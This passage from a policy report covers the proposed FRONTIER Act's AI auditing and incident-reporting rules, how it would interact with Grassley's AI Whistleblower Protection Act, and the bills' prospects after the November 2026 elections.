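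Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's summary of the bill covers audits, licensing and penalties but not whistleblower protection.

The FRONTIER Act would nonetheless make Grassley's bill more useful if Congress passed both. Suppose a company hid a serious incident that the FRONTIER Act required it to report. An engineer who told her supervisor or a senator would be reporting a breach of federal law during AI development, which Grassley's bill covers, so she would not have to argue about how dangerous the incident was. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without any whistleblower protection, companies would have to report serious incidents, but the people most likely to notice a breach would still depend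 on state law for protection.

Press accounts do not report that Obernolte or Trahan cited the exit agreements as a reason for either measure. WLRN instead links the many AI proposals of that summer to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack could explain some of the urgency, but it happened in July, and most of the FRONTIER Act's duties were already in the 4 June draft.

Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" in September. He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the separate pieces could be recombined into one bill in time for a House vote in December.

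### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. On 5 November, Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending, and no report of its passage had appeared by the start of December.

Unpassed bills will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Unless the current Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in its last weeks, through the defence bill or otherwise, someone will have to introduce it again. Grassley will then be in the minority, as he was when he wrote to Altman in August 2024, and will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee.

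The change of majority need not hurt the bill, since three of its five original cosponsors were Democrats and a Democrat could introduce the next version. Interest in AI is also higher than it was in 2025. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. But Congress has still not settled which committee should handle AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take work away from their own committees.
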